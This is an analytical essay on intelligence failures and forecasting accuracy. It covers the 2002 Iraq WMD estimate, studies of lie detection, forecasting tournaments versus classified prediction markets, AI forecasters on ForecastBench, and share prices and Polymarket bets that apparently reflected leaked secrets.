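In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They also judged that it had germ weapons, mobile laboratories for making them, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, no germ-weapon stocks, no mobile laboratories and no substantial chemical stockpile. The agencies were right about little except that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the permitted range.

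According to the WMD Commission, analysts started from Iraq's history. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had successfully hidden programmes, and could not account for all the weapons it had once declared. The analysts therefore assumed it probably still had some and wanted more. The commission considers this a reasonable hypothesis.

The next few years brought little to support it. In 1997 the agencies' joint nuclear committee had "no firm evidence" of a restart. It thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not say whether that period had begun. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and a year later the committee still had no specific evidence, but noted that Iraq now had more opportunity. In December 2000 analysts again reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken major steps towards restarting the programme. After nine years they still had not concluded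 that it was back, though they were not much more confident that it was gone.

In March 2001 US analysts learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA decided they were most likely for centrifuges. The tubes could have been used that way, but they had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought rockets were the more likely use, and the IAEA agreed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the rocket experts, said the tubes were poor choices for rockets. Its analysts later told the commission that they had not known the tolerances required for the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it was based on or comparable American rockets.

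Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Iraq would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so analysts could reasonably give the statement almost no weight, but they had no grounds to count it as evidence for centrifuges. Distrust of Iraqi officials was also no reason to disregard the tubes' match with the declared rockets, a physical fact that anyone could check. The commission said the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

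Analysts also attributed missing evidence to Iraqi concealment. The CIA acknowledged that it had little information about Iraq's programmes, but suggested that this was partly because Iraq was good at hiding them. In 2001, satellite images contradicted what an informant codenamed Curveball had said about mobile germ laboratories, and analysts put the discrepancy down to Iraqi deception. This cannot work as a general rule, because finding nothing can make hidden weapons more likely only if finding something would make them less likely.

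Curveball was inventing his story. German intelligence controlled access to him and refused to let the CIA question him until 2004. The political scientist Robert Jervis reports in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that only one American had met Curveball before the war, and came away sceptical. Some CIA officers thought the best way to validate a source was to check whether his information fitted everything else they had. So Curveball's reports seemed reliable because they matched what analysts believed, and the reports in turn made analysts more confident in those beliefs. Pasechnik's case may have made such a source more believable, since he too had described a hidden germ-weapons programme. But the British could question Pasechnik themselves and then visit the sites.

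The error about germ weapons then spread to chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues on chemical weapons had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The main direct evidence for growing chemical stocks was satellite imagery of lorries at ammunition depots, which later turned out to show ordinary maintenance and supply work. The United States had also more than doubled its imaging of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, so some of the apparent increase in activity probably came from having more pictures. The analysts did not realise how much the imaging had increased.

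The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its programme unless a very well-placed and reliable human source had told them so. That standard was almost impossible to meet, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop. Kamil had said in 1995 that no weapons stocks remained. Around that time, British intelligence judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a significant hidden stock of chemical weapons, which was closer to the truth than the American view in 2002.

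Agreement among the agencies made the case look stronger than it was. The CIA said that without the tubes it would not have concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion on other grounds. Jervis suggests that its analysts may have believed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa because a technical failure kept them from receiving a CIA message that discredited those reports. The two agencies' reasons undermined each other, but the estimate listed both among those that believed in a restart. Foreign agencies also seemed to support the case, but they had been sharing reports without naming their sources, so several could have been relying on the same person.

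### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq was unusual in obstructing inspectors when it had little left to hide. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group in its later stages, concluded that Saddam wanted the world to think he had more weapons capability than he did (PBS, 2004). The group found that Iran was the main reason for his interest in such weapons. At the same time, he sought relief from sanctions, which required him to convince the United Nations that the weapons were gone.

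Jervis describes Iraqi scientists who would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. The regime also saw private meetings between scientists and foreigners as a security threat. An analyst who asked only whether innocent people would be this obstructive would have reached the wrong answer, because secretive governments may hide things out of habit or fear.

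The British made similar mistakes with their arithmetic. They estimated that Iraqi plants could produce 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agent a year and assumed two years of production at full capacity, which gives 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, records that Lord Butler's official 2004 review called the upper end of the estimate a worst case. Analysts kept using the estimate, but after May 1991 they stopped explaining where it came from, so a later reader could easily mistake it for a finding about actual weapons. The same could happen to an estimate of a rival's AI chips that assumes every factory ran at full capacity.

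### Was suspicion reasonable?

Butler also found that assessments tended to be "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", and the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) accepted this conclusion. American analysts also worried in 2002 that they might be facing another surprise like that of 1991. But some reaction was surely right, because they had learned that Iraq could hide a large programme from them and so should have given less weight to not seeing one.

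Jervis defends the analysts more than the official inquiries do. Saddam had pursued banned weapons before, had money and skilled technicians, and had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. Other governments reached the same general conclusion from different scraps of evidence, and nobody, including opponents of the war, proposed anything close to what is now thought to be the truth. In Jervis's view, the case against Saddam would have met the standard of proof that civil courts use, but not the stricter one for criminal convictions. He argues that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

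That difference matters a lot when scoring a forecast. Suppose one analyst had given 95% to the claim that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and another 70%. Both would have been wrong, but their Brier scores would have been 0.90 and 0.49. A government might also act differently if it thought the chance that Iraq had no active programmes was 30% rather than 5%.

Jervis also doubts that the dissenters were simply more careful. The State Department's analysts rejected the story about uranium from Niger mainly because they thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught. They were right, but they relied largely on their background beliefs, as the majority did. This makes it harder to tell in advance which dissenters to trust.

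The defence is much weaker for the last few months before the war. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and by early 2003 Iraq was cooperating and they were finding no active programmes. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, calls it a puzzle that neither the Americans nor the British re-examined their estimates. After the errors of 1991, analysts could reasonably start from a high probability that Iraq was hiding weapons, but they should have lowered it when inspectors found nothing at suspected sites. Further inspections could have given them much more confidence that Iraq had disarmed, though never proof.

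Politics may explain some of this. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and Jervis came largely to agree, at least about the main conclusions. But he also suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they said, and stopped doing serious and unbiased work. Prados (2008) goes further, arguing in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the analysis conformed to what officials had already said in public. The CIA had drafted a public "White Paper" on Iraq's weapons in July 2002, before the estimate it was supposed to summarise.

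The timing partly supports both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judges that unclassified American assessments were fairly reasonable until the October estimate, which suggests that something more recent than the shock of 1991 influenced the estimate. But the CIA had adopted its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the public campaign for war. Analysts also told the commission that they leaned towards the worst case because troops were about to face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not tell the estimate's readers this.

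### How well people detect deception

Deception succeeded 91% of the time in Barton Whaley's study of military surprise, *Stratagem* (1969), but attackers often achieve surprise without it, so this rate does not show how much the deception added. More strikingly, defenders correctly judged only one of the study's ten leaked attack plans. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

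An attacker only has to mislead the enemy until the attack starts, perhaps for a few weeks, whereas Biopreparat had to keep its secret for years while thousands of people came and went. Whaley's success rate for military deception therefore probably overstates how often a long-running technical programme can stay hidden. But attackers reveal the truth when they attack, which the owner of a secret laboratory may never do.

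Psychologists have tested people's ability to spot individual lies much more thoroughly. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, people watched or listened to a stranger and decided whether the stranger was lying, with no other evidence to check. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truthful statements but only 47% of lies. People whose jobs involve detecting lies, such as police officers, did no better than others.

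An observer's impression of whether someone is lying is almost worthless as evidence, because observers judge 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2. If a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that a company's spokesman is lying about an unreleased model, and then concludes from watching an interview that the spokesman is lying, the probability should rise to only about 12%.

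The result applies fairly directly to judging a defector or an official from their manner, but much less to an organisation, which also leaves purchase records, buildings and former employees. Interviewers can use such evidence to help detect lies. *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig et al., 2006) tested this with 82 police trainees, who questioned people who either had or had not committed a mock theft. Half of the trainees were taught to hold back the evidence at first, so that guilty suspects would contradict it. They judged correctly 85% of the time, against 56% for the others. Inspectors can do something similar with a state that does not know how much they have found. However, the experiment was small, and its suspects were not trained in deception or backed by a security service.

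### Does a structured method help?

After 2002 many people recommended that analysts consider alternative explanations more systematically. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it, and ignores items that fit every explanation equally well.

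The method would have helped with parts of the tubes problem. Analysts using it would have seen that Iraq's secretive buying fitted both explanations, since sanctions made it hard for Iraq to import anything, and that the tubes' match with the declared rockets favoured the rocket explanation. But the Army's experts had wrongly said that the tubes' tolerances were finer than rockets needed. Analysts would have entered that as strong evidence for centrifuges, and the method would not have corrected the error.

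Experiments have found little evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes analysts more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence in stages about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. ACH is meant for professional analysts, but it reduced the tendency to favour a first explanation only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

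Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran a more direct test in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. They trained about half of a group of 50 intelligence analysts in ACH, then gave all 50 a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts used clues to estimate the probabilities that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the group that used no set method. Simple statistical adjustments helped much more than the training. Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

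Nobody in the experiment planted false clues, and the analysts received a complete list of tribes. Analysts studying a hidden programme have neither advantage. In 2002 nobody suggested that Saddam had destroyed his weapons but was afraid to look weak, so any table of hypotheses the analysts drew up would have omitted that explanation. Averaging their judgements would not have helped much either, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, and most of the analysts working on Iraq had started from the same assumption.

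## Whether access to secrets makes forecasts better

Governments spend heavily on intercepted messages, satellite pictures and agents' reports because they expect these to improve analysts' judgments. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, backed two projects that together allow a rough test of that expectation. One recruited members of the public to forecast world events from the news. The other let analysts with security clearances bet on similar questions inside the government's classified network.

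One comparison found a gap in accuracy of close to 30%, but much of that gap probably has nothing to do with secrets. People often summarise the result as superforecasters beating the analysts by 30%, although the comparison wasn't between those two groups.

### How the Good Judgment Project won

In IARPA's forecasting tournament, from 2011 to 2015, five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions that intelligence agencies had chosen. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the subjects included oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of their daily forecasts.

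The forecasters were amateurs but not a random sample of the public. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of them over the first two years. All had a bachelor's degree, nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and all had taken about two hours of tests to get in. The project randomly assigned some to training and some to teams of about 15. The training taught people to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Forecasts were also more accurate from people who were open-minded, reasoned well, knew more about politics and often revised their forecasts. Each year the project put the top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They went on to improve, which suggests that luck was not the main reason for their high scores.

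The project then combined the forecasts. Its best algorithm took people's latest probabilities, gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and good test results, and pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1. The last step, called extremising, makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each learns something different that raises her estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, which is too low.

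Extremising goes wrong when everyone relies on the same evidence. If the analysts of 2002 had all put the chance that Iraq had active weapons programmes at 70% because they had read Curveball's reports, the same adjustment would have moved them to 84% and worsened their Brier score from 0.49 to 0.71. Forecasters of a hidden programme may often share evidence in this way, since there may be only one leak to go on.

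### The classified market

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz describe the other project, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, trading points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. Its funding ran out in 2020.

The agencies hardly used the market. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew the market or the tournament, and 60% blamed bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of an office responsible for using the forecasts or managers' fear of a record of their mistakes. More than half said decision makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities. One of these officials argued that few major decisions depend on whether the chance of something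 is 20% or 40%. An analyst admitted thinking the market was a pastime for bored colleagues, which suggests that the average participant probably made little effort.

A market's rules can also affect its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets in which a program always quoted a price were more accurate than markets in which traders had to find someone to take the other side. The classified market used the more accurate design, but it had far fewer potential traders than a public market.

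### Where the 30% came from

David Ignatius reported the figure in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to secret data. NPR reported a similar claim, and *The Washington Times* (2014) repeated it in a story about ordinary people out-predicting experts who had inside information.

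The study usually cited for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues compared Good Judgment's forecasts with the classified market's on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions. They note that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column came out, and they don't know what Ignatius had seen.

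Goldstein found that Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market, measured by Brier score. But that method pooled superforecasters with a much larger number of ordinary participants. Nobody compared superforecasters alone with the market that year, although members of the project later described the result that way in print. The comparison was also with a market price, not with an average analyst or an official intelligence estimate. Tetlock, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was more careful, saying that the project beat a market of professional analysts by "25 or 30 percent".

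The following year, a market open only to superforecasters did about as well as the winning algorithm. So superforecasters would probably have beaten the classified market too, but that conclusion combines results from different years and different questions.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb (2022), contains the most informative comparison. How well public forecasters did against the classified market depended on how researchers combined their forecasts. A plain average did notably worse than the classified market, and a prediction market that Good Judgment ran for some of its public forecasters did about as well. Only the weighted and extremised forecasts did much better. Nobody applied the same weighting and extremising to the analysts' forecasts, which might have improved them just as much.

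Goldstein's team also chose the winning method from about twenty after seeing the scores, which normally makes the winner look better than it is. That probably matters little here, because several other methods scored within 2% of the winner.

Effort and incentives also differed. Good Judgment's forecasters received $150 gift cards for a year's work, while the analysts forecast for points on top of their jobs. Analysts could also pick their questions, so some may have forecast outside their specialty. People with clearances may also give secret information too much weight. In a comment on the review by Yagudin and colleagues, a co-author of a white paper on forecasting cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better.

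The public and classified markets were about equally accurate. If their traders were equally skilled and motivated, secrets added almost nothing on these questions. But if the public traders were better forecasters or tried harder, access to secrets may have helped the classified traders match them. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that gave secret files to a randomly chosen group of forecasters.

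### Before and after reading a secret report

A 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner contains something close to that experiment, although they designed it to test whether the classified market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. They drew 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them as questions on the market. Since the reports used phrases like "cannot rule out" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities missed the outcomes by 30 percentage points on average, and those inferred from the reports missed by 42.

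Both the market's traders and the people who wrote the reports had access to secrets, so the gap in their accuracy doesn't show how much access helps. The traders had newer information, because the market's questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was no larger after long delays, and it remained when the readers took recent events into account.

David Mandel, who had tested analysis of competing hypotheses on intelligence analysts, replied in 2019 that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out a benefit from the market. Each reader had made a personal forecast just before estimating what the report implied, and the two numbers were strongly correlated. Readers whose own forecasts were accurate also tended to find accurate forecasts in the reports. To a large extent, then, the study had compared the market with five readers, whose own forecasts were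 about as accurate as the market's. Mandel's objection is convincing, especially since the reports were so vague that on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by 50 points or more.

To judge the value of secrets, we can compare the readers' personal forecasts before and after they read each classified report. Their accuracy improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, a difference that could easily be chance. When readers changed their minds, they usually moved towards the report's forecast. In 37 cases they moved away from it, and 32 of those changes were improvements. In those 32 cases, they had apparently found good evidence in the report and drawn a better conclusion from it than the report's writers had.

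The result comes from only thirty-seven cases. The readers were also cleared analysts who had probably seen other secret material on the same subjects, so one more report would add less for them than for an outsider. Still, the result suggests that an agency might gain more by showing forecasters its evidence than its conclusions.

### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

Two much larger sets of judgments seem to support different conclusions about how well national security professionals forecast. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' probabilities were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts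 in an earlier study by Tetlock. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, particularly on hard or important questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that used words instead of numbers.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Two-thirds of them would have scored better by giving every statement a 50% chance.

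| | Canadian forecasts | Officials' survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 15 regional specialists, with review by managers | 1,894 officials, each answering alone |
| What they judged | Statements in their own reports | 30 to 40 statements set by the survey |
| Average Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Usual error | Too cautious | Much too confident |

Both results can be right because the tasks were very different. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager and to sceptical readers. They also wrote the statements themselves, so they could concentrate on matters where they had something definite to say. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which is probably easier to judge than most of the survey questions. The officials answered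 questions on many subjects quickly and with little at stake, and Friedman describes their answers as a measure of intuition rather than finished analysis.

Selective scoring doesn't explain the Canadian result. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those too vague to convert to a probability. The Brier score worsened only to 0.090 when they included the ambiguous cases with partial scores, and to 0.097 when they treated the vague forecasts as 50%. But nobody without a clearance was forecasting the same events for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the accuracy came from access to secrets and how much from expertise, review or easy questions.

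The forecasts in the two studies need opposite corrections. Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian forecasts more extreme by raising their odds to the power of 2.2, which cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 4. The same formula would turn the NATO officials' 90% into 99%, for statements that were true 57% of the time. A minister therefore needs an agency's record to know which way to adjust its probabilities. Reading for two minutes about the overconfidence of earlier participants improved the officials' average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274.

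Friedman also found a bias that matters for suspected secret programmes. Some officials judged a statement, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, while others judged its opposite. The average probabilities for the two should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. An analyst who is asked only whether a state has a covert AI project may also give too high a number. Asking for separate probabilities that a suspicious building holds a secret project, a commercial data centre or something else would make overestimating harder, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

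### AI systems as forecasters

By July 2026, AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically level with the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. ForecastBench generates some questions from data series, such as share prices, and takes others from forecasting platforms. The platform questions depend more on judgment about one-off events, and Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on them.

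The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems answering different questions now. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to this, and to the large share of questions on which access to data matters more than judgment. The July results removed the big lead superforecasters then had on the platform questions, but the human baseline still dates from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but it also argued that AI does worse when data are sparse, which would matter for secret programmes if that still holds.

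A direct contest gave a similar result to ForecastBench. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a margin well within the range of chance, compared with 20 points a year earlier. On yes-or-no questions, a 1.25-point lead means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did, in relative terms, and a 20-point lead means about 18% lower. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

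AI systems also make it easier to test how much information improves forecasts, because researchers can give the same forecaster the same question with different material. Metaculus ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, and changed only how they did their research, with one bot doing none. The bot using the AskNews news service scored higher than the one without research, but their margins of error overlapped. The benefit from reading the news was surprisingly small, although this may partly reflect how well this older model used what it found. An agency could run the same test with classified files, which would avoid the differences in skill and effort that complicate the contest between Good Judgment and the analysts.

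Older comparisons between forecasters with unequal access to information are harder to interpret. Yagudin and colleagues describe one that compared the classified market's forecasts with those of individual analysts and InTrade, a public betting site. InTrade scored so well that Yagudin and colleagues suspect the questions were easy or the site was lucky.

### Events that were going to become public

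Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers would become public, because otherwise nobody could have scored them. Even the classified market's administrators settled questions mainly from the BBC, Reuters and the *Economist*, or from at least two independent reports. Most of Friedman's questions were about the present rather than the future, but anyone could look up the answers. So these studies test how well people predict events much more than how well they uncover hidden facts.

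Outsiders probably have a better chance on a question like whether a president will lose office than on one about a secret laboratory, because newspapers report many of the things that affect a president's survival. They report little about a secret laboratory, and better averaging can't supply evidence that nobody in the crowd has.

How much access would help depends on how well the other side hides. The imaginary monitoring system for covert AI projects shows this when one state in ten has a project. A forecaster who never hears the alarms can only say 10% for every state, and will have an average Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster with access would say 61% after an alarm and 3.4% after silence, and would average 0.056. That is 37% lower, slightly more than Good Judgment's best lead over the classified market. But if states use both the better hiding and the decoys from that example, access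 improves the score only from 0.09 to 0.089.

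## Markets that priced secrets, from the hydrogen bomb to AI launches

A market can draw on evidence that newspaper readers lack, because people who know a secret can make money by trading on it. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a company releases a new model by Friday. An engineer who knows that the release will happen on Thursday can buy the contract and expect to collect a dollar. Her buying pushes the price up, and other traders who notice the rise and suspect that somebody knows something buy as well. Anyone watching the market then sees a higher probability of a release by Friday.

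How much an insider can earn depends on how much money is on the other side. On the platform Manifold, a program sells "yes" and "no" shares. In the simplest case, it keeps the number of "yes" shares it holds multiplied by the number of "no" shares constant, as Rasooly and Rozzi explain in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. An insider who spends about 106 units of the platform's currency gets 201 "yes" shares and moves the price to 55%. If she instead spends about 3,360 units, she moves it to 95% and earns a profit of about 770 if the event happens. However much she spends, she can't make more than 1,000 unless other traders bet against her. Because she can earn so little in a small market, an employee with a good salary to lose may reasonably decide not to trade.

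Share prices can also reflect a secret without anyone first writing a contract about it, as long as the secret affects a company's profits.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, wanted to know what fuel the new hydrogen bomb used. His colleagues who knew wouldn't tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the likely materials, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and followed their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the others. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND made him withdraw it.

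The memorandum is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspapers. Castle Bravo, the first American test of a bomb fuelled by solid lithium deuteride, took place on 1 March 1954. Lithium Corporation shares had risen from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test, a gain of 73%. Three weeks after the test they had gained another 48%. Over 1954 they rose 461%, while the three other companies Newhard followed gained 61% to 64%.

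These prices don't match Alchian's memory. He recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memorandum in January, before the test. The shares actually ended 1953 slightly below where they started, and first reached $13 in late March 1954. He may have misremembered the prices, or written the memorandum after the test, which would make it less of a forecast.

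Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, used an event study to check whether the shares were already behaving unusually in late 1953. This method estimates a share's normal returns and adds up how far its actual returns differed from them. When Struby estimated normal returns from the first seven months of 1953, Lithium Corporation's extra gains were statistically significant for most of the time from mid-November to mid-December. But when Struby added data from after March 1954, the gains were mostly insignificant until the end of that month.

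Public information can also explain some of the rise before the test. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain lithium. On 30 November 1953 Lithium Corporation reported earnings of 26 cents a share for nine months, up from 3 cents a year earlier. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and listed the company among lithium producers.

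Alchian was right about lithium, but he was choosing from a short list. If there were four candidates, a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time, so one success is weak evidence that secrets can be inferred from share prices. His case was also unusually convenient because a small company depended heavily on one product. Newhard left out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto because they were too large and varied for their work on bomb materials to affect the share price noticeably. Someone using this method to find a secret AI project would likewise learn more from a small supplier of one specialised component than from a giant chip company.

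### Secret orders to overthrow governments

A larger study, *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011), gives better evidence that secrets can reach share prices. It examined American-backed attempts to overthrow the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. Each government had seized property from foreign companies, or in one case seemed likely to, and those companies stood to gain if it fell. Declassified documents gave the dates of 22 secret events, most of them decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. The study measured how the companies' share prices moved after each date, adjusting for general market movements and for how much each company had at stake.

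A company that had lost all its assets would have gained 9.4% more than expected within four days of a secret authorisation, and 13.4% more within 16 days. No company in the study had lost everything; the average one had about 18% of its value at stake, so it gained about 1.6% more than expected over four days. The gradual rise suggests that the information spread slowly from a few people to many.

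A leak is a more convincing explanation because shares in a fully exposed company fell by 11.7% within four days when a government secretly called off an operation. General optimism about a coup would not explain a fall after a secret cancellation. The shares also had not been rising before the authorisations, as they might have if traders and officials were reacting to the same public news. Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders, but the companies and the CIA had close ties. Allen Dulles, who ran the agency during most of these operations, had been on the board of United Fruit, the main company in the Guatemalan case.

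There was no effect for Cuba, where American hostility was so open that a secret order may not have been news, and no clear effect for Chile. Because the average covers only five countries, adding a few more could change it a good deal.

Even where the effect was real, an outsider could hardly have used it. United Fruit's shares gained about 2.4% in the four days after an authorisation, but they typically moved by about 1.2% a day, which implies ordinary four-day swings of about 2.3% if the days were independent. A gain of 2.4% or more would then occur by chance in about one four-day period in seven, so a Guatemalan official who treated every such rise as a warning would have had a false alarm about every six weeks. Dube and colleagues found the pattern because they knew the dates and could average over many events. A forecaster has to infer the date of a secret decision from the price, which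 is much harder.

### Bets on OpenAI's launches

Prediction markets now offer contracts on AI companies. In February 2026 WIRED's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reported that OpenAI had dismissed someone for using its confidential information on markets such as Polymarket. Polymarket records bets on a public blockchain under digital wallet addresses rather than names, so anyone can study the trades without knowing who made them.

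Unusual Whales, a financial data company, analyzed trades for WIRED and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, going back to March 2023. It based this on factors such as the age of the account, its earlier trades and the size of the bet. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. The most striking cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

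OpenAI has not named the dismissed employee or described the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 77 positions belonged to that person. The dismissal is good evidence that at least one employee traded on confidential information, but it does not show that the other flagged traders did.

Anyone who looks only at winning bets will overestimate how many insiders there are. Imagine 1,000 new wallets that each bet heavily on an unlikely launch date. Fifty belong to insiders, who all win. Of the other 950, one in ten wins through luck or good guesswork. An investigator who starts with the winners will find 145 suspicious wallets, only about a third of which belong to insiders.

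The browser cluster is stronger evidence than a single win, since 13 strangers would rarely make the same correct bet by chance. But the bettors may have known each other, followed the same rumour or copied an early bettor, and one person may have opened several of the wallets. It would help to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome in those 40 hours, but WIRED's report doesn't include that number. A leak still seems the most likely explanation for so much new money arriving so late, though the source may have been a business partner or a journalist rather than an employee.

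Another flagged bet is weaker evidence. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded with it again. The dispute was already front-page news, so an attentive reader could have made the same bet.

WIRED describes an anonymous Polymarket trader, nicknamed the "Google whale", who made over $1 million on Google-related questions, including one about the year's most-searched person. The answer was in Google's own data, so an employee with access could have known it while everyone else had to guess.

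### Longshot bets on military action

Information from armies and governments leaks into these markets too, and the sample there is much larger. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers all 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The group looked for longshots, which it defined as bets of at least $2,500 placed within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, at most 35% of such bets should win.

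| Type of market | Share of longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Political markets | 25% |
| Military and defence markets | 52% |

In the military markets, longshot bets succeeded much more often shortly before the markets ended. In the last 12 hours, more of them won than lost.

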